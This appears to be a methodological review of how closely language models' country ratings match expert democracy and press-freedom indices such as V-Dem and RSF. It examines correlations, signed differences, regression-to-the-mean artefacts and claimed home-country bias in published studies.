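The chance figure is the average penalty over every possible pairing of an expert code with a model code. Suppose the experts give five countries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Exact agreement is 60%. The two misses, each by one level, give an average penalty of 2/5 = 0.4, against 3.6 by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.6 = 0.89. A second model gives 4, 1, 2, 3 and 0, swapping the best and worst countries. Its exact agreement is also 60%, but its average penalty is 32/5 = 6.4, against 4.0 by chance, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 6.4/4.0 = −0.6.

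### Across countries or within one country

A study of many indicators produces a table with a row for each country and a column for each indicator. Researchers can correlate the model's ratings with the index's down a column, to test whether the model reproduces the differences between countries on one indicator, such as media freedom. They can also correlate the ratings along a row, to test whether the model reproduces one country's strengths and weaknesses, such as clean elections but weak courts. Weidmann and colleagues correlated the model's ratings with V-Dem's along each country's row of 53 indicators, then averaged the results over all 171 countries.

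A high correlation is usually easier to achieve across countries than within one, because countries differ so much. A model with only a rough idea of which countries are free can separate Norway from North Korea on almost any indicator. Within Norway, nearly all the scores are high, so the model has to get small differences right.

The correlation r between a model's scores and the benchmark can be much lower across indicators within one country than across countries on one indicator, even if the model's errors are the same size. If the errors are unrelated to the benchmark, r equals s / √(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores and e is that of the errors. If e is 0.5 levels and countries' scores on an indicator have a standard deviation of 1.2 levels, r is 1.2/1.3 = 0.92. With the same e, if one country's scores across indicators have a standard deviation of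 only 0.5 levels, r is 0.71.

Correlations across indicators within a country can also overstate agreement. V-Dem's scales differ in their number of levels, so in a country with top marks throughout, the experts' codes are 3 on some indicators and 4 on others. A model that always picked the top level would get a perfect correlation just from the lengths of the scales. Converting every indicator to a range of 0 to 1 first removes this effect. Some indicators also tend to score lower than others nearly everywhere, so a useful check is to correlate a country's scores with the indicators' world averages, which contain no information specific to that country.

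### Changes from year to year

High agreement on levels is weak evidence that a model tracks change. Suppose that in the year after the constructed example, Q's index score falls from 75 to 69 and S's rises from 45 to 47, while model A's ratings stay the same. Model A has missed both changes, yet the correlation between its ratings and the new scores is still 0.987. To test whether a model tracks change, the researcher has to subtract each country's earlier score from its later one, for both the model and the index, and correlate the differences.

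Expert indices often disagree with each other about change within countries over time. Kolczynska and Buerkner (2021) compared indicators of the rule of law and found high correlations across countries but surprisingly low ones within countries over time, some of them negative. Different indicators also led to opposite conclusions about how the rule of law affects popular support for democracy.

Ruohonen appears to find the opposite for press freedom, with a single common factor explaining almost 97% of the variation within countries over time. But he calculated this in the measures' original units. RSF's index runs to 100 while the others span only a few points, so RSF's movements alone could produce most of that figure. His data also contain little change to study, since Freedom House's measure stayed the same in 83 of 147 countries between 2013 and 2020.

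Some of the changes V-Dem records may not be real. Pemstein and colleagues note that its experts tend to judge whole periods, and the coding software lets them apply one rating to many years at once. In its notes to version 14, V-Dem warns that estimates can shift significantly because experts have left the project, and it strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer ratings. A sensible test of a model would exclude those scores, measure change over five or ten years, and focus on countries whose change is large compared with V-Dem's uncertainty intervals.

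### Why a negative slope is not proof of slant

To check whether a model is harsher on some countries than on others, a researcher can plot the signed difference against the benchmark. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) did this with RSF's index and six models in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*. The pooled slope was −0.251, so the difference fell by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of press freedom. They concluded that the models disproportionately underestimate press freedom in freer countries.

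The algebra shows why this does not follow from the slope alone. The slope of any variable on B is its covariance with B divided by the variance of B. For the difference M − B,

slope = cov(M − B, B) / var(B) = cov(M, B) / var(B) − 1.

The covariance of M and B is r × s_M × s_B, where s_M and s_B are the two standard deviations, and the variance of B is s_B². Therefore

slope = r × s_M / s_B − 1.

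If the model's ratings and the benchmark have equal spreads and r is 0.75, the slope is −0.25 even when the model has no slant. The slope is zero only if r × s_M equals s_B. When r is below 1, this requires the model's ratings to be more spread out than the benchmark.

The cause is random error. Suppose the experts and the model rate the same underlying press freedom with errors of the same size, and both average 60 across all countries. Countries that the experts score at 80 are more likely to have been overrated than underrated. The model does not repeat those errors, so its scores for these countries average, say, 75. Similarly, its scores average 45 for countries that the experts score at 40. The model therefore appears to underrate free countries and overrate unfree ones. But the experts' scores also average 75 for countries that the model scores at 80, so plotting the same differences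 against the model's ratings would make the model appear to overrate free countries.

Bland and Altman show this reversal in 200 pairs of finger and arm blood-pressure readings. The difference between the two readings correlated at −0.14 with the arm reading and 0.44 with the finger reading. They recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two measurements. The correlation in that plot is zero whenever the two measurements have equal spread, however low r is. For model A in the constructed example it is −0.96, which correctly indicates that the model's ratings of countries are closer together than the index's.

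Plotting against the average can still mislead. If a model has much more random error than the experts, its scores will spread more widely, and the plot will show a trend for that reason alone. Bland and Altman suggest measuring everything at least twice to estimate the error. Repeating a prompt captures only part of the model's error, because it shows how much the replies vary but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

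A slope of −0.25 could come from a correlation of 0.75 with equal standard deviations, or from a perfect correlation and a model whose standard deviation is three-quarters of the index's. The model pulls down its ratings of freer countries relative to the rest only in the second case, and even that might come from a tendency to avoid the ends of any scale. Researchers who report a slope should also report the correlation and both standard deviations. They should report the average difference separately, since a model can rate every country lower than the index does whatever the slope.

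### What counts as close agreement

A correlation of 0.8 or an average error of half a level means little on its own. It is useful to compare the model's result with those of a single expert, a rival index and a simple predictor.

V-Dem's experts disagree more about some countries than others. Weidmann and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the experts' raw answers, averaged over the indicators, was about 0.25 levels for Switzerland and Denmark and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. A model that is off by a whole level on Libya is therefore doing about as well as a typical expert, but the same error on Denmark would be unusual for an expert. Some of this disagreement arises because experts place the thresholds between levels differently.

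To compare a model directly with an expert, the researcher should measure both against a benchmark that leaves that expert out, because otherwise the expert is partly compared with themselves. If the benchmark is a plain average of six experts, an expert who is 0.5 levels from it is 0.6 levels from the average of the other five. This is possible with V-Dem because it publishes its experts' individual answers.

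Agreement between two individual experts is too low a standard for a model scored against a whole panel. Denney and DiGiuseppe give an example from the paired comparisons of survey answers about interest rates. Two people judging the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time. Always choosing the majority's answer would have matched 87.1% of the individual judgements, the highest rate possible. JEV reached 80.1%, above the agreement between two people but below this maximum.

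Rival democracy indices generally correlate highly. The web page *Relationships between democracy measures* gives a median correlation of 0.82 between pairs of measures that only sort countries into democracies and non-democracies. Graded scores can agree more closely. In Ruohonen's comparison of press-freedom measures across countries, one common factor explained 95% to 96% of the variation, about what would result if every pair had a correlation of 0.95. However, most of his measures came from V-Dem, so this overstates how well separate organisations agree. *Comparing Measures of Democracy* (Vaccaro, 2021) finds that democracy measures have generally become less interchangeable since the 1980s, and advises researchers to check their results with more than one measure.

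These figures compare countries with one another, so comparing them with the within-country average of 0.64 that Weidmann and colleagues report for GPT-4o would be unfair. In another way, a rival index is too easy a standard, because Freedom House and V-Dem differ partly by design, while a model given V-Dem's own wording is asked to rate the same thing as V-Dem's experts.

Rich countries tend to be more democratic, so a model could agree closely with a democracy index by rating countries mostly by income. *Measuring Democracy* (Paldam, 2021) found that income shares one common factor with all eight democracy indices it studied, except in a sample of oil exporters and countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Those countries make a good test because a model that relied on income would overrate the rich autocracies among them.

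The researcher can also calculate a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after accounting for income. With I for income, it is

(r_MB − r_MI × r_BI) / √((1 − r_MI²)(1 − r_BI²)).

If the model's ratings correlate at 0.80 with the benchmark and at 0.75 with income, and income correlates at 0.70 with the benchmark, the partial correlation controlling for income is (0.80 − 0.525) / 0.472 = 0.58. Income therefore explains part of the agreement between the model and the benchmark, but a fair amount remains after controlling for it.

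Last year's score is a much harder baseline to beat. Only 877 of the 9,041 V-Dem codes that Denney and DiGiuseppe used had changed since the year before, so copying the old codes would have matched 90% of them. The best model matched 54%. The comparison is unfair as a test of knowledge, because copying uses V-Dem's own data while the model was given a recall task, but it matters to anyone hoping to update an index with a model. The best model matched 38% of the changed codes, all of which copying gets wrong by definition. Before counting that as evidence that a model's answers reflect new events, a researcher should check how often it gave the old code instead.

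Any comparison with a baseline also needs a margin of error. Denney and DiGiuseppe drew 2,000 random samples of countries, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap between two models in each. They sampled whole countries rather than single answers because a model that misjudges a country on one indicator will often misjudge it on others. Treating the 9,041 answers about 171 countries as independent would make the margin of error too small.

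## How closely models match V-Dem's democracy ratings

The most direct evidence comes from two studies that put V-Dem's questions to language models for most of the world's countries. Weidmann and colleagues tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test in September 2026 with three newer models. All five models chose the same level as V-Dem about half the time, and most of their misses were by one level.

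### The original test

The study by Weidmann and colleagues has two versions. The March 2025 preprint covers 54 indicators. The journal article, published online that July and in print in 2026, covers 53, apparently because the team dropped a question on multiparty elections that V-Dem asks only about election years. With 171 countries, that makes 9,063 questions per model. The main results are the same in both versions, but the number of questions Llama failed to answer rose from 45 in the preprint to 129 in the article, or 1.4% of the article's total. GPT-4o failed to answer 5 in both.

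The indicators include torture, censorship, the independence of courts, equality in health care and the distribution of power between men and women. Each prompt described the model as an assistant who evaluates political systems, then gave V-Dem's question, the wording of each answer level, the country and the year 2023, without worked examples. Neither model answered outside the scale. The exercise cost less than €150. The team estimates that human coders would have cost several tens of thousands of euros.

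The study compared the models' ratings with the whole-number category that V-Dem derives from its measurement model. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. In the best-matched countries, it reached 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Llama.

These are averages of correlations within each country, so they measure, for example, whether a model correctly rates a country's elections as freer than its courts. Neither study reports correlations across countries, which would measure whether the model ranks Norway above Hungary, the kind of comparison many readers would expect from a study of democracy ratings. Those correlations would probably be higher.

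Neither study reports how closely each indicator's world average would have matched V-Dem's ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 0.64 comes from knowledge of particular countries. Weidmann and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check this.

### Ratings above and below the experts'

Weidmann and colleagues also calculated signed differences. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 levels below V-Dem's on average, and Llama's were 0.5 levels above. GPT-4o's average rating for a country was below V-Dem's in about 80% of countries, and Llama's was above in 97%.

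A difference of half a level matters in practice. One V-Dem indicator covers how often members of the executive embezzle public funds, with "often" and "occasionally" among the possible answers. A model that rated countries half a level too leniently on average would place about half of them one category too high.

Adding 0.28 to all of GPT-4o's ratings would remove the average difference but leave the correlation at 0.64, because it would not correct errors in the pattern of a country's strengths and weaknesses.

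### Results for newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old. Denney and DiGiuseppe put the same 53 questions to GPT-6 Luna, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They also rescored the original answers from GPT-4o and Llama, and got 0.63 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.64 before. The table shows results for the 9,041 cases in which V-Dem has a score.

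| Model | Correlation within countries (95% interval) | Mean signed difference | Same level | Within one level | Average miss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | −0.16 | 54% | 92% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 (0.61 to 0.64) | −0.09 | 52% | 91% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 (0.57 to 0.61) | −0.17 | 51% | 89% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 (0.62 to 0.65) | −0.28 | 49% | 90% | 0.61 |
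| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.52) | +0.50 | 46% | 82% | 0.72 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if every miss of more than one level is counted as two levels. For Luna, 39% of answers missed by one level and 9% by more, so the average miss is 0.39 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.57 levels. The true average is slightly higher if some answers missed by three or four levels.

JEV's lead is small but clear. Its correlation with V-Dem's ratings was 0.05 higher than Luna's (95% interval 0.04 to 0.07), and it matched V-Dem's level 2.7 percentage points more often. Luna is two years newer than GPT-4o, but its correlation was no higher. Its ratings were much closer to the experts' on average, however.

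That average makes Luna look more accurate than it is. Its signed difference was −0.09 but its average miss was at least 0.57, so its errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Using the same assumption about larger misses, Luna's downward errors come to about 0.33 levels per answer and its upward errors to 0.24. GPT-4o's come to 0.45 downward and 0.17 upward, so it was harsh on most countries but often too generous on individual indicators. Only Llama's errors went overwhelmingly one way, with 0.11 downward and 0.61 upward.

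The scoring method affected the results about as much as the choice of model. When Denney and DiGiuseppe used the probability-weighted mean instead of the most likely level, JEV's correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.59 to 0.67. Qwen with the weighted mean therefore did about as well as JEV with the most likely level. Using only the most likely level evidently loses many of the distinctions these models can make.

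None of the three newer models is a flagship. Luna is a low-cost model, and Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a local machine. TypeSafe, which sells JEV, does not disclose the model's size. Luna and Qwen also answered with reasoning switched off. But all three finished training after V-Dem had released its scores for 2023, so their training data may have included some of those scores, which was not possible for GPT-4o and Llama.

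No one seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest current models. These might do better, since they probably have more information about small countries and could reason through the evidence before answering. But more information about a country would not be enough to determine where V-Dem's experts draw the line between "somewhat" and "mostly" respected.

### Countries on which the experts disagree

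Weidmann and colleagues asked whether models could help most with countries that human experts find difficult to rate. In the preprint, they measured difficulty by the standard deviation of the experts' raw answers, which ranged from about 0.25 levels in Denmark and Switzerland to about 1.25 in Rwanda and Libya. Experts disagreed less about rich and democratic countries. A country's income and its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index together accounted for 59% of the variation in disagreement.

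Both models' ratings were very close to V-Dem's average for the countries on which experts agreed. As disagreement grew, GPT-4o's ratings fell further below V-Dem's and Llama's rose further above them, so averaging the two models' ratings cancelled much of the difference. The pattern is the same in the journal article, which measures disagreement by the width of V-Dem's uncertainty interval instead of the standard deviation. The interval accounts for differences in how experts use the scale.

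One possible explanation is that the models know less about these countries. The preprint cites earlier research in which language models recalled fewer facts about non-Western countries. If missing information were the cause, the models should do worst on matters that journalists and human rights groups seldom write about. Weidmann and colleagues tested this in El Salvador and Niger, two countries that the models rated inaccurately. They picked four indicators on which information should be easy to find, such as whether the state bans parties, and four on which it should be hard to find, such as how far political power depends on wealth.

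There was no clear difference between the indicators that should have been easy to observe and those that should have been harder. GPT-4o rated Niger too harshly on every indicator, while Llama came close to the experts. In El Salvador, GPT-4o came closer, and Llama was far off even on the indicators that should have been easy. These results suggest that missing information isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because it rests on eight indicators in two countries and on the team's own judgement of what is easy to observe.

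Niger is also an awkward test case because the army overthrew its elected government in July 2023. A rater who thinks mainly of the months after the coup will give much lower scores for 2023 than one who considers the whole year. GPT-4o's harsh scores for Niger could reflect a different reading of the question.

### Attitudes or thresholds

Weidmann and colleagues conclude that models have political "attitudes", with GPT-4o a pessimistic observer and Llama an optimistic one. But the two models could set different thresholds for each rating, as human experts do, while having the same beliefs about how countries are governed.

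V-Dem's measurement model shows why ratings of real countries cannot easily settle the matter. Suppose that a model perceives every country as c points worse than the experts do. In the formula for the probability of each answer, z − c then replaces the country's true position z, and each term becomes

F((τₖ − (z − c))/σ) = F(((τₖ + c) − z)/σ).

The right-hand side describes a model whose estimates for every country match the experts' but whose thresholds are all c points higher. A uniformly pessimistic rater therefore gives the same answers as a uniformly strict one.

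A difference in thresholds could also make the gaps grow in countries on which experts disagree. In an invented example, an indicator has levels from 0 to 4, the experts' thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the typical error of perception is σ = 0.5. A strict model's thresholds are 0.5 higher than the experts', and a lenient model's are 0.5 lower. The experts and both models perceive countries equally well. A rater's average answer is the sum of the chances that the rater's perception exceeds each of the four thresholds.

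| | Free country (z = 3) | Middling country (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average answer | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation of experts' answers | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Strict model's average answer | 3.98 | 1.50 |
| Lenient model's average answer | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The free country lies so far above the top threshold that moving the threshold hardly changes its rating. The middling country lies close to several thresholds, so the strict model rates it half a level too low and the lenient model half a level too high. Experts disagree about it because small errors in their perception also change their ratings. Both models would appear to fail on a seemingly difficult country, even though they have as much information about it as about the free one.

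Measuring difficulty by V-Dem's uncertainty interval does not fully remove this effect. On the original answer scale, the interval cannot extend above the top level, so it is usually narrow for countries with near-perfect scores.

Forcing models to pick a whole number probably doesn't explain their harshness. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's figures, weighting the levels by their probabilities left the signed differences almost unchanged, at −0.20 for JEV and −0.18 for Qwen. A preference for particular digits cannot explain why JEV is about as harsh as Qwen if, as TypeSafe says, JEV evaluates each level by its wording alone, without seeing its number or the neighbouring levels. The remaining explanations are how the models interpret the wording and what they have learned about the countries.

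The consistency that Weidmann and colleagues found looks more like a general tendency to rate high or low than political sympathy. A model that favoured certain kinds of government would probably overrate some countries and underrate others, but Llama overrated nearly all of them. The evidence supports the term "attitude" only in the sense of this steady tendency, and does not establish that either model holds a political view.

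A human expert with the same tendency would attract little attention. V-Dem adjusts its published scores for strict and lenient experts, whereas the models' answers were compared without adjustment. GPT-4o's average difference of 0.28 levels is also small compared with the spread of 1.25 among the experts on Rwanda. But a strict model affects the ratings of all 171 countries, while a strict expert usually affects only one, where several colleagues help balance the result.

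V-Dem's anchoring vignettes, the short descriptions of imaginary countries, would allow a better test. The vignettes contain everything a rater needs, so a model that rated them too harshly would be placing its thresholds differently. If it matched the experts on the vignettes but still underrated real countries, its beliefs about those countries would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also add a language model to V-Dem's measurement model as another rater and estimate its thresholds for each indicator from its 171 answers. Weidmann and colleagues suggest a similar approach for combining several language models. Neither study ran these tests.

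How to correct GPT-4o's low ratings depends on their cause. If its thresholds are too high, adding 0.28 to every answer would lift Denmark above the top of some scales and still leave countries in the middle too low. Adjusting the thresholds would avoid both problems. If the ratings are low because the model has wrong information about particular countries, it needs better information about them.

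### Changes over time and other indices

Both studies cover a single year. Songhori makes a rough test over longer periods by comparing models' decade-by-decade scores for the power of civil society with V-Dem's civil society index. The correlation over time was 0.89 for China, 0.87 for France, 0.74 for Chile and 0.70 for the United Kingdom, but −0.10 for the United States. Songhori attributes the US result to V-Dem's scores for American civil society, which stay high and nearly flat, so there is almost no change for the models to match.

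The high correlations are weaker evidence of a close match than they seem. Any two series that rise over the long run will correlate strongly, even if their changes happen at different times, and one score per decade gives few points to compare.

Songhori also compared changes in the models' scores for state power with changes in a V-Dem indicator, and found correlations near zero for most countries. That indicator measures the state's authority over its territory, which is already close to the maximum in established states, while the models were rating a much broader idea of state capacity. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can track political change.

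There is even less evidence on other democracy indices. There seem to be no published tests that compare a current language model's country ratings, made from memory, with Freedom House's scores, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, or Polity, a long-running American dataset that places governments on a scale from autocracy to democracy.

*Using NLP to measure democracy* (2015) describes a program that learned to score countries from news articles, trained to reproduce an existing index that combined several democracy ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with Polity and −0.74 with Freedom House. The second figure is negative because Freedom House then gave higher numbers to less free countries. Some of this agreement came from the training, because the combined index drew on both Polity and Freedom House. The program also had more trouble with countries that received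 little press coverage. It predates today's language models and worked quite differently, so its correlations don't show how well those models would perform.

More recently, *From Text to Events* uses language models to extract political events from Freedom House's country reports for 1990 to 2024. The models read each report rather than rating the country from memory, so the work tests comprehension, not whether a model can reproduce Freedom House's scores.

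The V-Dem results may not apply to Freedom House's ratings. The two organisations ask different questions, and Freedom House's analysts start from the previous year's scores. A model could, for example, rank countries in much the same order as both organisations but rate them more harshly than V-Dem and more leniently than Freedom House.

Researchers are also considering using models to assist V-Dem's experts. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann outline a pilot in which an OpenAI model with web access gathers background information with references and proposes provisional ratings. The experts would then check the information. The pilot uses version 16 of V-Dem and prepares for an experiment during the coding of version 17. Experts do not currently record the facts behind their scores, so the referenced information could make the ratings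 easier to verify. However, scores from experts who had seen a model's material would no longer be a fully independent benchmark for testing models.

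## How closely models match press freedom and corruption indices

Nearly all the evidence on press freedom comes from one study. In early 2025, Loaiza and colleagues had six models answer the Reporters Without Borders (RSF) questionnaire for 180 countries and compared the results with RSF's 2024 World Press Freedom Index. They concluded that models underrate press freedom almost everywhere. The data support this, although the scoring may account for part of the difference from the index. They also concluded that models underrate press freedom most where the press is freest, but this is largely a statistical effect. Their third conclusion, that models favour their developers' home countries, is convincing only for DeepSeek and China. No one seems to have published a comparable test for corruption.

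### The press freedom test

The six models were ChatGPT and Gemini from the United States, DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Mistral from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. RSF's questionnaire has 117 questions: 33 on political conditions for journalism, 25 on legal conditions, 25 on economic conditions, 22 on sociocultural conditions and 12 on safety. Loaiza and colleagues added a country's name to each question, as in "In Cameroon, is the broadcast licensing process transparent?", and told the model to reply with only the letter of an answer. Each model answered 21,060 questions.

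Each question has two to five possible answers, ranked from best to worst. Following RSF's rules as they understood them, the team gave the best answer 100 points and the worst 0, with equal steps in between, so five answers are worth 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. They then averaged the points within each of the five categories. They compared these averages with RSF's category scores because RSF does not publish scores for single questions.

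| Model | Mean signed difference | Countries underrated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −16.8 | 97% |
| Gemini | −16.8 | 96% |
| Falcon | −16.6 | 89% |
| Qwen | −16.0 | 93% |
| Mistral | −11.9 | 87% |
| DeepSeek | −5.6 | 71% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of countries that the models underrated as 71% to 93%, but the results section gives 96% for Gemini and 97% for ChatGPT.

A shortfall of 16.8 points is about two-thirds of a step on a question with five answers. The gap was much smaller on V-Dem's indicators, where GPT-4o was 0.28 levels below the experts on a 0–4 scale, or 7 points out of 100. The two figures may describe different models, because Loaiza and colleagues give ChatGPT's version only as "GPT-4.0".

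DeepSeek's close match may depend on the answer format. In a second analysis in the appendix, labelled as open-ended answers, the regression lines imply that the models' scores are on average roughly 12 to 23 points below RSF's. DeepSeek's gap there is about 13 points, larger than Qwen's or Falcon's. Every model is harsher than RSF in both analyses. However, a column labelled "open-ended" in another appendix table repeats the multiple-choice results, so one of the labels must be wrong.

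The team also shuffled the order of the answers, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. All six models still gave lower scores than RSF. But the shuffled runs covered only 22 countries, and the appendix compares them with results for all 180. In the shuffled runs, DeepSeek scored 9 to 10 points below RSF and Qwen about 11 points below. The differences from the full results could come from the order of the answers or from the choice of countries.

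### Whether the scoring could cause the shortfall

A fifteenth of each country's score in RSF's index comes from a count of abuses against journalists, which the study left out. Including it might well raise the models' scores, since a country with no recorded abuses would presumably get full marks on that part, although Loaiza and colleagues expected it to lower them further. Judging by the study's regression lines, RSF's average score was about 56 and ChatGPT's was about 40. If every country got 100 for the missing part, ChatGPT's average would rise by (100 − 40)/15 = 4 points. The omission can explain at most a quarter of ChatGPT's shortfall, but by the same calculation it could explain up to 3.3 points of DeepSeek's 5.6-point shortfall. The team says that dropping the whole safety category did not change the results, but the appendix does not contain that analysis.

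The scoring of non-answers is another possible cause. In the sample question, "No opinion" is the third of five options, so it is worth 50 points. The study does not report how often the models chose it. A model that always did would score every country at 50, only 6 points below RSF's average, so non-answers cannot explain an average of 40. They would, however, lower the scores of the freest countries and raise those of the least free.

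A better check would be to score the experts' own answers the same way and see whether the result matches the published index, but only RSF has those answers. If RSF converts them differently, for example by leaving out "No opinion", that alone could make the models' scores too low or too high. A fault in the scoring would also affect all six models, which fits the finding that all six fell short of RSF's scores. On V-Dem's indicators, by contrast, GPT-4o was harsher than the experts and Llama was more lenient. But DeepSeek came 11 points closer to RSF than ChatGPT did, and both models' answers went through the same conversion, so at least some of the difference comes from how the models answer.

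The models may also apply stricter rating thresholds than RSF's respondents. A journalist who has dealt with a country's licensing authority for years may call the process completely transparent because it works as well as anyone there expects, while a model trained on text about licensing around the world may answer "Yes, completely" for only a handful of countries. Loaiza and colleagues did not test for this.

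They acknowledge that they used only one benchmark. Ruohonen found that press freedom measures agree closely, but his method compares how they vary and would not detect a constant gap between them, so a model's ratings could be 17 points harsher than RSF's and no harsher than Freedom House's. A second comparison would be easy, since Weidmann and colleagues have published GPT-4o's and Llama's answers to V-Dem's questions, which include six on the media: censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, bias, range of perspectives and criticism of the government. If GPT-4o's answers to those six were only slightly harsher than those of V-Dem's experts, the large shortfall would more likely come from RSF's questionnaire or its scoring.

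### Whether models are harsher on freer countries

Loaiza and colleagues base their claim that models are harsher on freer countries on the pooled slope of −0.251. Random error alone could produce this slope, because the slope equals r × s_M/s_B − 1, where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the benchmark, and s_M and s_B are their standard deviations.

The study reports neither the correlations nor the standard deviations, but both follow from figures that it does report. For each model it gives the slope b and R², the share of the variation in the differences that the regression line explains. Since the model's score is RSF's score plus the difference,

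s_M/s_B = √(1 + 2b + b²/R²) and r = (1 + b) / (s_M/s_B).

For DeepSeek, b is −0.177 and R² is 0.0705. The first formula gives √(1 − 0.354 + 0.444) = 1.04, and the second gives 0.823/1.04 = 0.79. The table shows the results for all six models.

| Model | Slope (reported) | Spread relative to RSF's (calculated) | Correlation with RSF (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.18 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
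| ChatGPT | −0.19 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Mistral | −0.32 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Gemini | −0.33 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | −0.36 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Falcon | −0.67 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The scores of four models vary at least as much as RSF's, so these models are not compressing the scale by marking down the freest countries. Their negative slopes come entirely from imperfect correlation. Mistral and Falcon do compress the scale somewhat, but if their scores varied as much as RSF's and the correlations stayed the same, their slopes would still be −0.27 and −0.60.

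Falcon's results in the open-ended analysis also suggest that it often picks the wrong letter, rather than that it has a strong prejudice against free countries. Its correlation with RSF rises to about 0.73, and its slope shrinks to −0.28. A strong prejudice would be unlikely to vanish with a change of answer format, but a model that often picks the wrong letter would do better when it no longer has to pick one.

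The pooled slope is a little puzzling, because the six separate slopes average −0.34 and a pooled slope for the same data should be close to that. They differ possibly because the pooled slope uses each country's overall score, while the separate slopes use the five category scores. Averaging over categories cancels some random error, which would bring the slope closer to zero.

Models may still treat particular free countries unfairly. Researchers could test this by sorting countries into free and unfree with a second index, so that RSF's errors no longer affect both sides of the comparison.

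### The explanation from published criticism

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the models' training data. In free countries, journalists can report on pressure from owners, lawsuits and attacks on colleagues. Negative news also spreads further than positive news, so the data contain a great deal of criticism of the press in Denmark or Canada. Authoritarian governments suppress such reports, so fewer of them reach the training data.

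This is partly plausible. Journalists write far more about censorship and violence than about ordinary days when nobody interferes with a newspaper, which could lead a model to rate every country too harshly. It is less clear why the effect should be stronger for free countries. A government that silences its own press can't stop foreign newspapers, exiled journalists or RSF from writing about it, and much of that writing is in English.

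Several findings also fit the explanation badly. ChatGPT and Gemini rate the United States higher than their treatment of other countries predicts, and so, according to the appendix, does the Chinese model Qwen. The explanation implies that they should rate it especially low, because the American press writes at great length about its own failings. Weidmann and colleagues found that GPT-4o came closest to the experts on V-Dem's indicators in countries on which the experts agreed, which were mostly rich democracies. A surplus of published criticism should have lowered its ratings most in those countries, although most of the indicators concern matters other than the press.

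In a larger study, Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham found the opposite relation between information and ratings. They analysed more than 20 million queries that asked ChatGPT to compare places, for example by safety. ChatGPT tended to rank a country higher when it had more information about it, Euronews (2026) reports. Most of the questions had little to do with institutions, so the same may not hold for press freedom. A direct test would compare countries with similar RSF scores and check whether models give lower ratings to those with more critical writing in English about their press.

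### Home bias

Home bias is the amount by which a model rates its developer's country more favourably than its treatment of other countries predicts. According to the appendix, DeepSeek scored China 20.9 points above RSF but scored other countries an average of 5.6 points below RSF, a difference of 26.5 points. Loaiza and colleagues estimate home bias as the coefficient on the combination of model and home country, in a regression that also includes a separate term for each.

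The study defines home bias as what remains after accounting for a model's average harshness and its slope, but the equation it prints accounts only for the average. Under that equation, a model with a negative slope will appear generous to any country with a low RSF score, including its own, and harsh on any country with a high one. To allow for the slope, one can compare the home country with the model's regression line at that country's RSF score. In the 2024 index, RSF scores were about 23 for China, 31 for the United Arab Emirates, 67 for the United States and 79 for France.

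| Model and home country | Model's score minus RSF's | Home bias in the appendix (average only) | Home bias allowing for the slope (calculated) | Home bias in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, China | +20.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemini, United States | −10.2 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT, United States | −11.4 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Mistral, France | −14.8 | −2.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Falcon, United Arab Emirates | +1.4 | 18.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

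The main text also gives Qwen a home bias of 9.2 for China, but the appendix has no figure for it.

The calculation explains two contradictions in the paper. Falcon's home bias is 18.0 in one place and 1.9 in another, and Mistral's is negative in the appendix and in a chart but positive in the text. The figures in the main text are close to those calculated with an adjustment for the slope, so the team probably used both methods without saying which figures came from which. DeepSeek's 11.5 doesn't match the result of either method.

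Adjusting for the slope nearly eliminates Falcon's apparent favouritism, because Falcon overrates unfree countries in general. The same adjustment increases the estimated favouritism of the two American models. Both still rate the American press more than 10 points lower than RSF does, but they underrate it by less than they underrate the press in comparable countries.

Each home-bias estimate rests on a single country, and models miss many countries by several points in one direction or the other. The study calls most of the results highly significant, but in the appendix each home-bias figure has exactly the same standard error as that model's average shortfall. This suggests that the standard errors reflect uncertainty about the average elsewhere and ignore how far a single country usually lies from the fitted line. From the reported slopes and R², ChatGPT's category scores typically miss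 its line by about 0.7 of RSF's standard deviation and Gemini's by about 0.8. If that standard deviation is around 18 points, the typical miss is 12 to 15 points. Averaging the five categories would reduce the scatter, but a gap of 7 or 10 points for one country may still be ordinary. Calculating the same gap for all 180 countries would show where the home country ranks. DeepSeek's 20.6 for China would probably stand out, but the American figures might not, particularly as Qwen also favours the United States.

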